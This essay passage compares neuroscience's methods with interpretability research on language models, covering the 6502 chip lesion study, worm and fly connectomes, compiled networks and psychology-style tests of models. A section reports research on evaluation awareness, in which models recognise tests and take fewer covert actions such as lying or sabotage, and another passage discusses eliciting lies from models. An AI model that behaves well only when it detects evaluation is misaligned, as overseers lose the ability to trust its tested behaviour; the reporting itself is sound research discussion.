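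Researchers can question a language model too, but they can't assume that its answers describe what is happening inside it. In the comments on the essay, one reader wondered whether labelled lies would be easier or harder to get from an AI than from a person. The author guessed that the first steps would be orders of magnitude harder with an AI, because GPT-3, the model they had in mind, did not lie reliably on request. They thought that once somebody had found the right prompt, collecting thousands of examples would be far easier than with people. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so getting labelled lies from them has probably become easier. In both people and models, a lie told on request may still differ from a spontaneous one.

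Introspection also reaches only a small part of the brain. Nobody can feel their simple cells detecting edges, and Hubel and Wiesel needed electrodes to find them. Some of the concepts in networks are familiar to us. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post on the same forum, mentions units for "Pokémon" and "Catholicism" that OpenAI's interpretability team had identified. Human concepts, on the other hand, can be foreign to other people. Another participant in the 2021 discussion doubted that he could ever really understand some of the string theorist Edward Witten's concepts.

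### Seventeen new leaders in 28 months

Neuroscientists can still find in cats the kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel described around 1960. Language models become outdated much sooner. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of the leading model on its capabilities index from February 2024 to June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. The count includes every increase in score, even those within the margin of error, so there were fewer than 17 clear changes. Still, by the time a research group has spent two years studying the best available model, newer models will have overtaken it.

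If a model's weights are open, a research group can keep a copy and study it for as long as it likes, even after newer models come out. The group need not start with a weak model, because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Findings about the brain are more likely to still matter in ten years. A finding about human vision will apply to people who have not been born yet, but researchers would have to check whether later language models work in the same way as the one they studied.

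### Subjects who recognise a test

A behavioural test is only useful if the subject would act similarly outside the test. Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may then behave differently.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Between an early and a late checkpoint of an experimental training run, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so safety training cannot explain the rise. In separate tests on OpenAI's o3, reasoning about being evaluated made the model less likely to take covert actions such as lying or sabotage. Good behaviour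 in a test may therefore partly reflect recognition of the test. The figures also leave out any cases in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it in writing. However, the researchers also found that models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed correctly.

Psychologists have worried for more than half a century that research participants do what they think the experimenter wants. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces this concern to Martin Orne, who noticed how hard participants tried to help. They played the "good subject" because they believed in science.

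Telling people what result is expected usually has only a small effect on their behaviour. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, each participant divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those who read that the researchers expected more generous gifts, 57 per cent later named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14 per cent of those who read nothing about it. But the first group gave away 35 cents on average and the second 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combined 252 results from 52 studies, did find an average shift towards the hypothesis of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would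 be about five cents in the dollar experiment. The effect varied so much that a new study might find a large shift towards the hypothesis or a moderate one away from it.

This apparent advantage of human subjects may not extend to tests for deception, because most people have little reason to hide how they would split a dollar. Such tests are more like a study that Woodley and colleagues describe, in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to gaming. Researchers can also return a model to the same state and rerun the test with different cues about its purpose, whereas a person who has guessed the hypothesis can't forget it.

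### The dispute over brains and matrices

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* also tries to explain why brains should be readable at all, given that evolution made no effort to make them so. One of its suggestions is sparse wiring. Suppose one unit's activation is $t + r$ and another's is $t - r$, where $t$ measures how much an image looks like a tree and $r$ how much it looks like a rock. A later unit connected to both can recover the tree signal, because

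$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t + r) + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - r) = t$$

A unit with only one incoming connection would always get some rock mixed in with the trees, unless an earlier unit represented trees alone. A neuron with 7,000 synapses can receive input from only a tiny fraction of the brain's other neurons, so the essay predicts that brains keep concepts more separate than densely connected networks do. This is plausible, but many neurons respond to several things in combination, so sparse wiring isn't enough to give each concept its own cell.

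The essay also cites *dropout*, a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step, as a source of difficulty. If each unit has a one in ten chance of being off, a concept stored in a single unit is lost a tenth of the time. If three units each store the concept, the chance that all three are off is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand, so training favors spreading each concept across several units. Many developers of large language models now train without dropout, so this is less of a problem for current models.

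A reader offered another explanation of the brain results, arguing that brains contain a lot of redundancy because they have to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control them. This redundancy is why a crude electrode works when it is in roughly the right place. On this view, training instead pushes a network towards compression, making it like the shortest program that does a job, which is very hard to read or modify. The author replied that dropout disturbs a network more often than accidents disturb a brain, and that a brain built to resist parasites should not have reward centres that are so easy to activate. He also argued that training changes all the parts of a network at once, so each part needs representations that the others can keep using.

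Neither side had a measurement that could settle the disagreement, much of which comes from the essay's definition of "interpretable". The definition covers both understanding a system's algorithms and being able to influence its behaviour predictably. Olds and Milner could influence a rat's behaviour without knowing how its brain computed reward. Redundancy may make that kind of control easier but the algorithm harder to find, because different parts can do the same job.

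*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* took almost the opposite position, arguing that matrices, the tables of numbers that hold a network's weights, are the most readable known way to build general intelligence. Anyone with the file can read the weights, and networks run their operations in step, whereas neurons fire at irregular times. It attributed most of the difficulty to what the models learn. Any system that predicts all kinds of human writing as well as they do must represent a great deal of the world, so it would be hard to understand whatever its design. If that is right, the same difficulty applies to brains, which also represent the world. One participant agreed that easier alternatives probably don't exist but objected that the structure of networks also adds plenty of difficulty.

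Another participant, who had spent years studying the brain, accepted that neurons are harder to read than matrices but thought the brain was easier to understand as a whole. Its regions do specific jobs, and those jobs can't move far. After a stroke, most recovery comes from surviving tissue at the edge of the damage, where neurons shift their connections by short distances. A person with electrodes in his brain could learn to feel less fear, but he probably couldn't move the same fear to a part of the brain the electrodes don't record.

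Artificial networks also have fixed wiring and learn only by changing the strength of their connections, but their wiring restricts them much less than brains' wiring does. In an ordinary dense layer, every unit can draw on every unit in the previous layer, so training can put a function almost anywhere. Once training stops, the function stays where it is, and a monitor that can find it will keep working until someone retrains the network.

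The participant who had studied the brain wanted engineers to keep the matrices but connect them in fixed ways through narrow channels. A defender of the matrix position welcomed the idea but doubted that an intelligent system could be very modular. Separate parts would not be enough if training still determined what each one does, as it did with V4-Pro's experts.

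## What complete access yields: a microprocessor, a worm and networks with known programs

The dispute over brains and matrices was partly about how much researchers can learn from a system that is completely open to inspection. Jonas and Kording had already tested this on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers fully understand. They analysed it as neuroscientists analyse a brain, to see whether they would arrive at what the engineers knew. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that they needed such a machine because neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without better data, and can't tell whether better data will help until they have tested the methods.

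### A chip with a known answer

The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches, connect to one another. The resulting wiring diagram was good enough to run Atari games in simulation. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of activity. They had the chip's complete connectome and a noiseless recording of every part, and they could disable any transistor. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the "behaviours" were three games starting up.

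They also knew what a good analysis ought to find. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other parts of the chip, such as the unit that adds the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The processor saves the result and reads the next instruction. The adding unit consists of one-bit adders. The simplest kind takes two binary digits $a$ and $b$ and produces

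$$\text{sum} = a \oplus b, \qquad \text{carry} = a \wedge b$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and $\wedge$ gives 1 only if both are. So 1 plus 1 gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which is binary for two. Each of these operations takes a few transistors. An electrical engineering student can follow the explanation from the instruction down to the transistor, and Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of it neuroscience's methods would recover.

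### What the standard methods found

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm designed to find cell types in connectomes to sort the transistors around three registers into groups with similar connections. Some groups made sense to an engineer. One contained transistors that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal what the circuit computes.

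Next they counted each transistor's switches from off to on as spikes. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus to get a *tuning curve*. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single neat peak like those in textbooks on vision. None of the five they show has any direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and what the processor is doing vary between stages of the game.

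The researchers then recorded which of 64 transistors switched on at each moment. Almost every pair was only weakly correlated, yet large groups switched on together far more often than they would if the transistors acted independently. This can happen because 64 transistors form 2,016 pairs, and that many weak correlations can add up to strong coordination. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and taken it as a clue to how neurons interact, but it is a weak clue, because the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

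Electrodes in a brain often pick up the summed activity of many nearby cells, called the *local field potential*. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching within each of several regions of the chip. The sums looked rather like brain signals. Their rhythms differed between regions, and their power was spread across frequencies in a way that some neuroscientists regard as a sign of a finely balanced state. On the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and are little help in understanding how information flows.

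They used the same regional signals to look for causal influence with *Granger causality*. The method predicts a signal $Y$ from its own past, then predicts it again with the past of another signal $X$ added, and compares the errors:

$$F_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{without } X}}{\sigma^2_{\text{with } X}}$$

$F$ is zero if $X$ adds nothing, because the two error variances are then equal, and about 0.69 if $X$ halves the error variance. The version used on the chip also accounts for the other regions' past activity. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that holds results) and that the instruction decoder influences the processor's status bits. But it also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the chip's manual, a researcher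 could not have told which of these results were correct.

Lastly they used all the transistors at once. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates a large table of activity, $X$, as a product of two smaller tables,

$$X \approx WH$$

so that each transistor's activity becomes a weighted sum of a few shared time courses. Jonas and Kording chose six time courses because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real and important signals, and this was arguably the most successful of the analyses. But the researchers could label the time courses only because they already had the 25 signals. Knowing that the chip has a clock is also a long way from knowing how it adds.

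### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording's best known result came from the lesions, in which they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, but it stopped all three games for 1,560, two games for 200 and only one game for 186. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) Calling the ones that stop only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors" would be like naming a brain area after the ability a patient lost, as neurologists have done.

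The chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong, because it dates from 1975 and the game from 1981. A transistor that only one of the three games happened to need while starting up still does something simple and general, such as carrying a digit in an adder.

The number of transistors labelled as belonging to one game depends on how many other games are tested. On average, each of the three games needs about 1,755 transistors, and a researcher who had tested only one game might call all of them its transistors. With one other game as a control, the average falls to about 129, because most of the 1,755 are needed for both games. With two controls it falls to 62. A fourth game would probably lower it again without any change to the chip.

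Lazebnik had foreseen something like this when he wrote about the radio. The biologists he imagined bought a large number of identical radios and shot them with metal particles at close range, to match each damaged component with a fault. This would identify components that are necessary for the sound, but a component such as the power cord can be necessary without explaining how the radio produces sound.

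The same mistake is possible with a language model. Switching off a unit could make the model fail one of three tests because the unit does something general that only that test requires.

### Three objections

Critics have replied that a chip is not a brain, and Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are large. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, brains contain much more redundancy, and evolution works very differently from a small design team. But most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of part and far fewer modules, and it does exactly the same thing every time.

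*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, makes a better version of the objection. Engineers design the levels of a computer to be independent, so that programmers can ignore the transistors and chip designers can ignore the games. Correlating transistors with a game therefore means looking for a relationship that the engineers worked hard to avoid. The levels of a brain were not designed to be independent. Learning gradually changes the same cells that produce the behaviour, which seems to leave some of them closely related to things in the world. Neuroscientists have found a cell in a human patient that responds to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and they can erase particular memories in animals. Training also changes a network's weights gradually, so the essay argues that neuroscience's methods should work better on networks than on the chip, and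 cites the many interpretable units researchers have found.

This is plausible, though its author presents it as a guess, and counting interpretable units leaves out the ones nobody could interpret. A language model can carry out whatever task its prompt describes, as a processor runs whatever program is in memory, so like the chip it probably has some general-purpose parts. According to the essay, researchers can find internal variables that track the world, and can sometimes steer behaviour by changing them, but they can't explain a brain or a language model as thoroughly as they can explain an engine.

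Another complaint is that the behaviours were too crude. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a game either starts or crashes, whereas damage to a brain usually changes behaviour more subtly. It describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron in zebrafish larvae while the fish swam against an apparent current, then destroyed small groups of cells that had been active during swimming. The effects varied widely. After losing one area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017) discussed the chip study as part of a broader question about whether anyone should try to infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the processor.

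Jonas and Kording agree with much of this. They say they would have learned far more from lesions if they had also controlled the code, for example by making the chip perform the same addition at every step. They didn't do this because neuroscientists have no equivalent. A task for a human volunteer nearly always involves attention, perception and movement as well as whatever the experimenter wants to study. Researchers can come much closer to this kind of control with a network, since they can choose the input exactly and compare two prompts that differ by one word.

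The third objection is that they tried only standard methods. NeuWrite West suggests working upwards from single transistors. A researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and record its output, do the same with small groups until the logic gates are clear, and then move on to adders and larger circuits. This would probably work on the chip, but the researcher has to know which transistors belong together before testing them as a group. NeuWrite West concedes that nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

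Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, changed the lesion method by damaging many parts at once. They used a tiny network that played Space Invaders badly, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. When they removed one unit at a time, unit 0 seemed unimportant, because removing it with all 11 of its connections did hardly any harm. But when they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to one of those 11, the connection from unit 0 back to itself.

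To deal with such interactions they used the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. It averages the difference a part makes over the possible combinations of other parts. Suppose that either of two units can do a job worth 10 points. Removing either one alone loses no points, so single lesions give both a value of zero, although removing both loses all 10. If the units are added in a random order, whichever comes first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. By this measure unit 0 was the most important in the network. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample them even in their small network. A Shapley value still measures only how much a part matters, so a full set of them for the 6502 would not show that some of its parts add numbers.

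### A second attempt on the chip

Kording returned to the chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). Wang and Kording trained a network to recognise causes on this particular chip, rather than relying on a general assumption about what causes look like, as Granger causality does.

To find which transistors affected which, they disturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the others and recorded which others changed within half a tick of the clock. True causes were rare, with about 300 among some 36,000 pairs in one stretch of Donkey Kong. They trained a transformer on undisturbed recordings of pairs from one half of the chip, labelled with these results, and tested it on pairs from the other half. Each method ranked the pairs by how likely one transistor was to affect the other. Its score is roughly the share of true causes near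 the top of its ranking. On Donkey Kong, the transformer scored 0.48, while correlation and Granger causality both scored 0.13. The transformer did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which it had not been trained on.

This large improvement supports the suspicion that the standard methods were part of the problem. But the transformer had to be trained on the known causes in half of the chip before it could find those in the other half, and neuroscientists don't know that many of the causes in any brain. Its output is also limited to a list of which transistors affect which, and Jonas and Kording could not read the computation from the wiring diagram they already had.

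Wang and Kording's disturbances also show why a wiring diagram is hard to read. The wires show which influences are possible, but which ones occur depends on the state of the whole chip. Disturbing transistor 452 affected few or hardly any others at two moments, but a large number at a later one. At that later moment, disturbing transistor 134 changed nothing, although its wires lead to other transistors.

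### The worm, the fly and the mouse

The chip's connectome made a perfect simulation possible. Whether a simulation counts as understanding depends on the definition. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that reverse engineering a circuit means summarising it faithfully and economically. A copy of all 3,510 transistors is faithful, but it isn't a summary. For a nervous system, even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to make a faithful copy.

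John White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after years of tracing its neurons through electron microscope images of thin slices. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used part of this map to answer a narrow question about one reflex, which was how a worm backs away from a touch on the head. They used the wiring of the touch cells to decide which neurons to kill with a laser, and so worked out the circuit.

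The worm's wiring diagram was less informative about the nervous system as a whole because, like any connectome, it omits the strength of the connections. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured the neurons' effects on one another directly, using light to activate a worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others in its head. They covered 23,433 pairs. The signals often failed to spread as models based on the anatomy predicted. One reason was that neurons also signal to cells they have no synapse with, by releasing small proteins that drift to them. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second. The measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

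A connectome leaves out signals that travel between neurons outside their physical connections. An artificial network has no such signals, so in this respect its weights are a better map than any connectome.

Forty years after White's map, nobody has fully explained how the worm's nervous system works. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm for a first real attempt to explain a whole nervous system from its molecules up.

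The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the whole brain. Every simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired at a threshold, and its likely chemical transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited others. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model predicted which neurons would take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. This is a better result than the chip study would suggest. But extending the mouthparts in response to sugar is close to a reflex, and the model leaves out learning and most of the chemical signals that change states such as hunger.

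In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined a circuit's wiring with an idea of what the circuit is for, which Jonas and Kording could not do with their methods. They built an artificial network with the connections of the fly's visual motion pathways and set the unknown connection strengths by training the network to detect movement in videos. The units that stood for the fly's known motion-detecting cells became sensitive to the direction of movement, as the real cells are. The wiring alone was consistent with many possible functions, and training on the task narrowed them down.

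The 2024 map also ended at the neck, so it could not show how the brain's commands reach the legs and wings. Preprints released in 2025 mapped the fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord.

Researchers have so far mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. In April 2025 an international project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which the Allen Institute's *The Digital Brain* compares to a grain of sand. The sample contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before the dissection, the researchers had recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they had the rare combination of wiring and activity for the same cells. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, including across different visual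 areas. This general rule about cortical wiring doesn't specify what any particular circuit computes.

The project also produced a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to new videos. Researchers can run experiments on the twin that would take far too long on a mouse. They then have to explain the twin, which presents the same problems as explaining any other trained network.

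In *From Pixels to Minds*, a review of connectome research, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will help create a new definition of "understanding" the brain, based on function. If accurate prediction is enough, a digital twin may count as understanding. It would not count by the standard of the chip study, because the researchers had a simulation of the 6502 that predicted every voltage perfectly and still could not find the adder.

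### Networks built around a known program

The chip was a useful test because people already knew how it worked. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends ordinary trained networks as a testing ground but acknowledges that they lack this advantage. If a method produces an attractive explanation of a network that nobody understands, there is nothing to check the explanation against.

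Researchers have therefore started to build networks around programs they already know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program ranks the items in a list by counting, for each item, how many others are smaller:

$$\text{rank}_i = \left|\{\, j \neq i : x_j < x_i \,\}\right|$$

For the list 7, 3, 9, the answer is 1, 0, 2. The compiled transformer carries out exactly this procedure, using attention to compare the items, so the program is the correct explanation of the transformer's weights.

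No training process would produce weights as tidy as Tracr's. The networks in InterpBench, a collection from 2024, are meant to be more realistic. They are trained in the usual way but also forced to follow a chosen program. Suppose the program adds three numbers by first computing $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. The trainers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the activations that are supposed to hold $s$ from the second run into the first. The network should now answer 12, because $s$ is 9 and $c$ is still 3. They penalise the network if it gives any other answer or if parts outside the intended circuit affect its output.

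Systems with known programs can be used to test measures of how good an explanation is. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten systems with accepted explanations, including a Tracr transformer and the 6502. For each system they wrote the correct explanation and some subtly wrong ones, then checked whether more than thirty published measures could distinguish them. The correct explanations of the 6502 described it in terms of its logic gates and in terms of the instructions it executes, which is the hierarchy that Jonas and Kording had hoped to recover.

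Many of the measures compare outputs or check whether the explanation's variables are present somewhere inside the system. None of these reliably distinguished right explanations from wrong ones in six cases designed to be difficult. Measures based on intervention did better, but their success depended on the details. The copying test described above, used as a score for finished networks, caught only two of the six wrong explanations. It evaluates only the final output, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps.

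The only family of measures that caught all six also disturbs the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation. A lamp might have a visible switch and a second switch, hidden behind a cupboard, that reverses the first. As long as nobody touches the hidden switch, "up means on" predicts the lamp perfectly, and no experiment with the visible switch will refute it. Researchers usually explain language models by naming a small circuit and treating the rest of the network as irrelevant, so their explanations are especially prone to this kind of error.

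Méloux and colleagues designed both the winning measure and the benchmark, which is a reason to wait for tests by others. Their result about how many tests are needed to detect a wrong explanation is easier to accept, because it follows from simple probability. They gave the ranking transformer a wrong explanation that fails only when the first item in the list is the smallest. In a list of ten distinct items in random order, this happens one time in ten, and they needed about 25 interventions to detect the error reliably. Detecting an explanation that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of cases takes a number of tests proportional to $1/p$, however large the network is. Common mistakes can therefore be found with few tests, but behaviour that appears once in ten million prompts takes tens of millions, unless somebody has an idea of where to look.

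For most of the systems in the benchmark, about 30 interventions were enough to reach a verdict on an explanation. No neuroscientist could do the equivalent in a living brain. But Méloux and colleagues supplied every explanation by hand, along with the rule for matching its variables to the parts of the system. Their measure can reject bad explanations but can't come up with good ones. It can also accept a wrong explanation if the matching rule is complicated enough to make almost anything fit.

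Access makes ideas about a system easy to test, but it doesn't supply the ideas. Jonas and Kording wrote that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Engineers know about the adders because they put them there. Lappalainen and colleagues got their idea from what flies use their eyes for, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise clock arithmetic in a small network because they knew the mathematics of the task. Nobody has a list of what a large language model contains, so researchers need another way to form a first idea of what to look for. One of the oldest is to study what the system does.

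## Psychology experiments on language models

Outsiders cannot read the weights of the leading language models, so they have to infer what happens inside from behaviour, as psychologists do. They can treat a model as a participant in an experiment by writing a task as a prompt, preparing versions that differ in one respect, and comparing the answers. Errors are the most informative because, as Marr pointed out, different algorithms fail in different ways.

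Visual search is a good example. People spot a red circle among green circles at a glance, however many green circles there are. If the other objects also include red squares, the search gets harder with every added object, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe the same pattern in models that accept images. The models were very accurate when one feature identified the target, but when they had to combine two, their accuracy fell as objects were added. They also made mistakes like reporting a red circle when the picture contained a red square and a blue circle. A system that stored each object as an indivisible whole should not make that mistake. Without any examination of the models' individual units, the errors suggest the hypothesis that the models represent colour and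 shape separately and process many objects at once, so that features sometimes end up on the wrong object.

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz made the approach well known in 2023, when they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a series of classic experiments on decision-making and reasoning. GPT-3 did as well as or better than people on problems posed as short stories, and it did better than people at choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. But small changes to the stories made its answers much worse, and it did poorly at causal reasoning. It also showed no sign of *directed exploration*, which means trying a machine because one knows little about it.

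### Easier and harder than testing people

A model doesn't get tired or bored, and an experimenter can reset it before each question and ask as many as she can pay for. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the probability of the same event many times. Its estimates varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do.

The most serious new difficulty is *contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data. Psychology's famous tests appear in textbooks and on web pages, often with the answers, so a model may answer from memory. Writing new items only partly solves this, because a model can still give the famous answer to a new story that has the same structure as a famous one.

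Models are also sensitive to wording. In one set of gambling problems that Ku and colleagues describe, models chose the option with the higher expected value almost every time if they wrote out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. It is hard to say which behavior reflects the models' real attitude to risk. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a subject can do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion, and a failure with one prompt is direct evidence only about performance.

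Finally, researchers have no clear population to sample. A psychologist who tests 200 people can estimate how people in general would respond and how much they differ. A thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate for that model with that prompt, but very little information about other models. The estimate may not even hold for the same product. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports an informal observation that GPT-4 reversed lists of words much better in the chat window than through the programming interface used in the study.

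### False beliefs and a transparent bag

Several of these difficulties affected tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. In the standard false-belief test, which dates from 1983, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Somebody then moves the object, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. A child who can represent the character's mistaken belief names the original place, and children usually learn to do this between the ages of four and six.

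Keller and Eisenmann review the results for language models in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a large set of published tests and found that it matched people on false beliefs and did better than them at understanding irony. But GPT-4 had probably seen many of the tests during training. When Chen and colleagues wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of its success.

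Tomer Ullman had already raised a more basic objection in 2023. In another classic test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she should now believe that it contains popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often answered as if she still believed it contained chocolate.

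This small change is more informative than another story with an opaque bag. A model that has only learned that characters in such stories tend to be mistaken could pass any number of opaque-bag stories, but it would fail when the character had no reason to be mistaken. GPT-3.5's success was not robust, meaning that it did not survive minor changes in the surroundings. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that we attribute internal representations to a system chiefly to explain behaviour that is robust in this sense.

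But the model may have had some representation of beliefs and still failed. Pi and colleagues (2025), whose work Keller and Eisenmann also describe, examined the errors that models made on Ullman's versions. Many occurred because the models did not work out that a person can see through a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out in the prompt, many of the errors disappeared. So Ullman's alterations tested knowledge of the physical world as well as theory of mind, and a model could fail because it lacked either one.

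GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations behind the models of 2026, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models are hard to assess with the same material because Ullman's examples have been public since 2023. A model that now answers them correctly may reason better about beliefs, or it may have learned about the transparent bag from discussions of it. To find out which, an experimenter has to invent alterations that nobody has published.

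### What a test measures

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to. Evidence that a test is valid for people doesn't show that it is valid for models, because a model might get the right answers without that ability, in ways that people wouldn't.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers by 9/5 and add 32, and in a second task to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. We would expect a person who can do the first task to do the second equally well. GPT-4 got 33 per cent right on the first and none on the second, where it answered 457.6 for 328 instead of 490.2. The difference is that the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the internet is full of pairs of numbers that fit it. To check whether one set of answers was simply easier to produce, McCoy and colleagues also chose inputs that gave both tasks the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44 per cent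 on the first task and still got nothing right on the second.

The 9/5 test measures a person's ability to multiply and add, but in GPT-4 it also measured familiarity with temperature conversion, and perhaps mostly that. A person could pass by memorizing a conversion table, but so few people have done so that the designer of a test for people can ignore the possibility. Human tests depend on many such assumptions, which nobody writes down because they are true of nearly everyone. An experimenter can check whether some of these assumptions hold for a language model by adding a version of the test that needs the same ability but is rare in the training text. If the model scores lower on that version, the original test was also measuring something else.

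### Predicting errors from the training task

The temperature formula was one of eleven tasks that McCoy and colleagues used. They chose the tasks by working out what habits a system should have if it is trained to predict the next token of internet text, rather than by listing important human abilities. They predicted, for example, that a model should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

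They tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "owl" becomes "bjy". They took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words produced the least probable set, with sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The three sets are equally hard for anyone who decodes one letter at a time, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the probable sentences correctly and only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. It could spell 99.9 per cent of a sample of common words, so a lack of access to the letters does not explain its errors.

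Bayes' rule shows why probability should matter. To decode a message, one wants the sentence that is most probable given the cipher text, and

$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{sentence}) \times P(\text{sentence})$$

The first term on the right measures how well a sentence fits the cipher text, and the second measures how common the sentence is. The second term makes no difference for a perfect decoder, because only one sentence fits, but it helps an imperfect decoder choose among several candidates. Suppose the cipher text of a message about building a bridge ends in "bjy". A model's decoding might favour "owl" over "own" by ten to one, while "own" is a thousand times more probable than "owl" after "a bridge of their". Multiplying these odds favours "own" by a hundred to one. If the decoding favoured "owl" by 100,000 to one, the combined odds would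 favour "owl" by a hundred to one instead.

GPT-4 did turn "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues had changed one word in each of their probable sentences to a similar but implausible one, and GPT-4 restored the plausible word more often than it gave the correct one. With rot-10, a much rarer cipher, its answers often had little to do with the message, and once it produced the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This also fits the formula, because a model that can barely decode the cipher has to rely almost entirely on what is common in text.

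A sorting task makes it less likely that the cipher results had some other cause. GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. The gap is probably not due to sorting backwards being harder, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82 and 80 per cent), which web pages mention about equally often.

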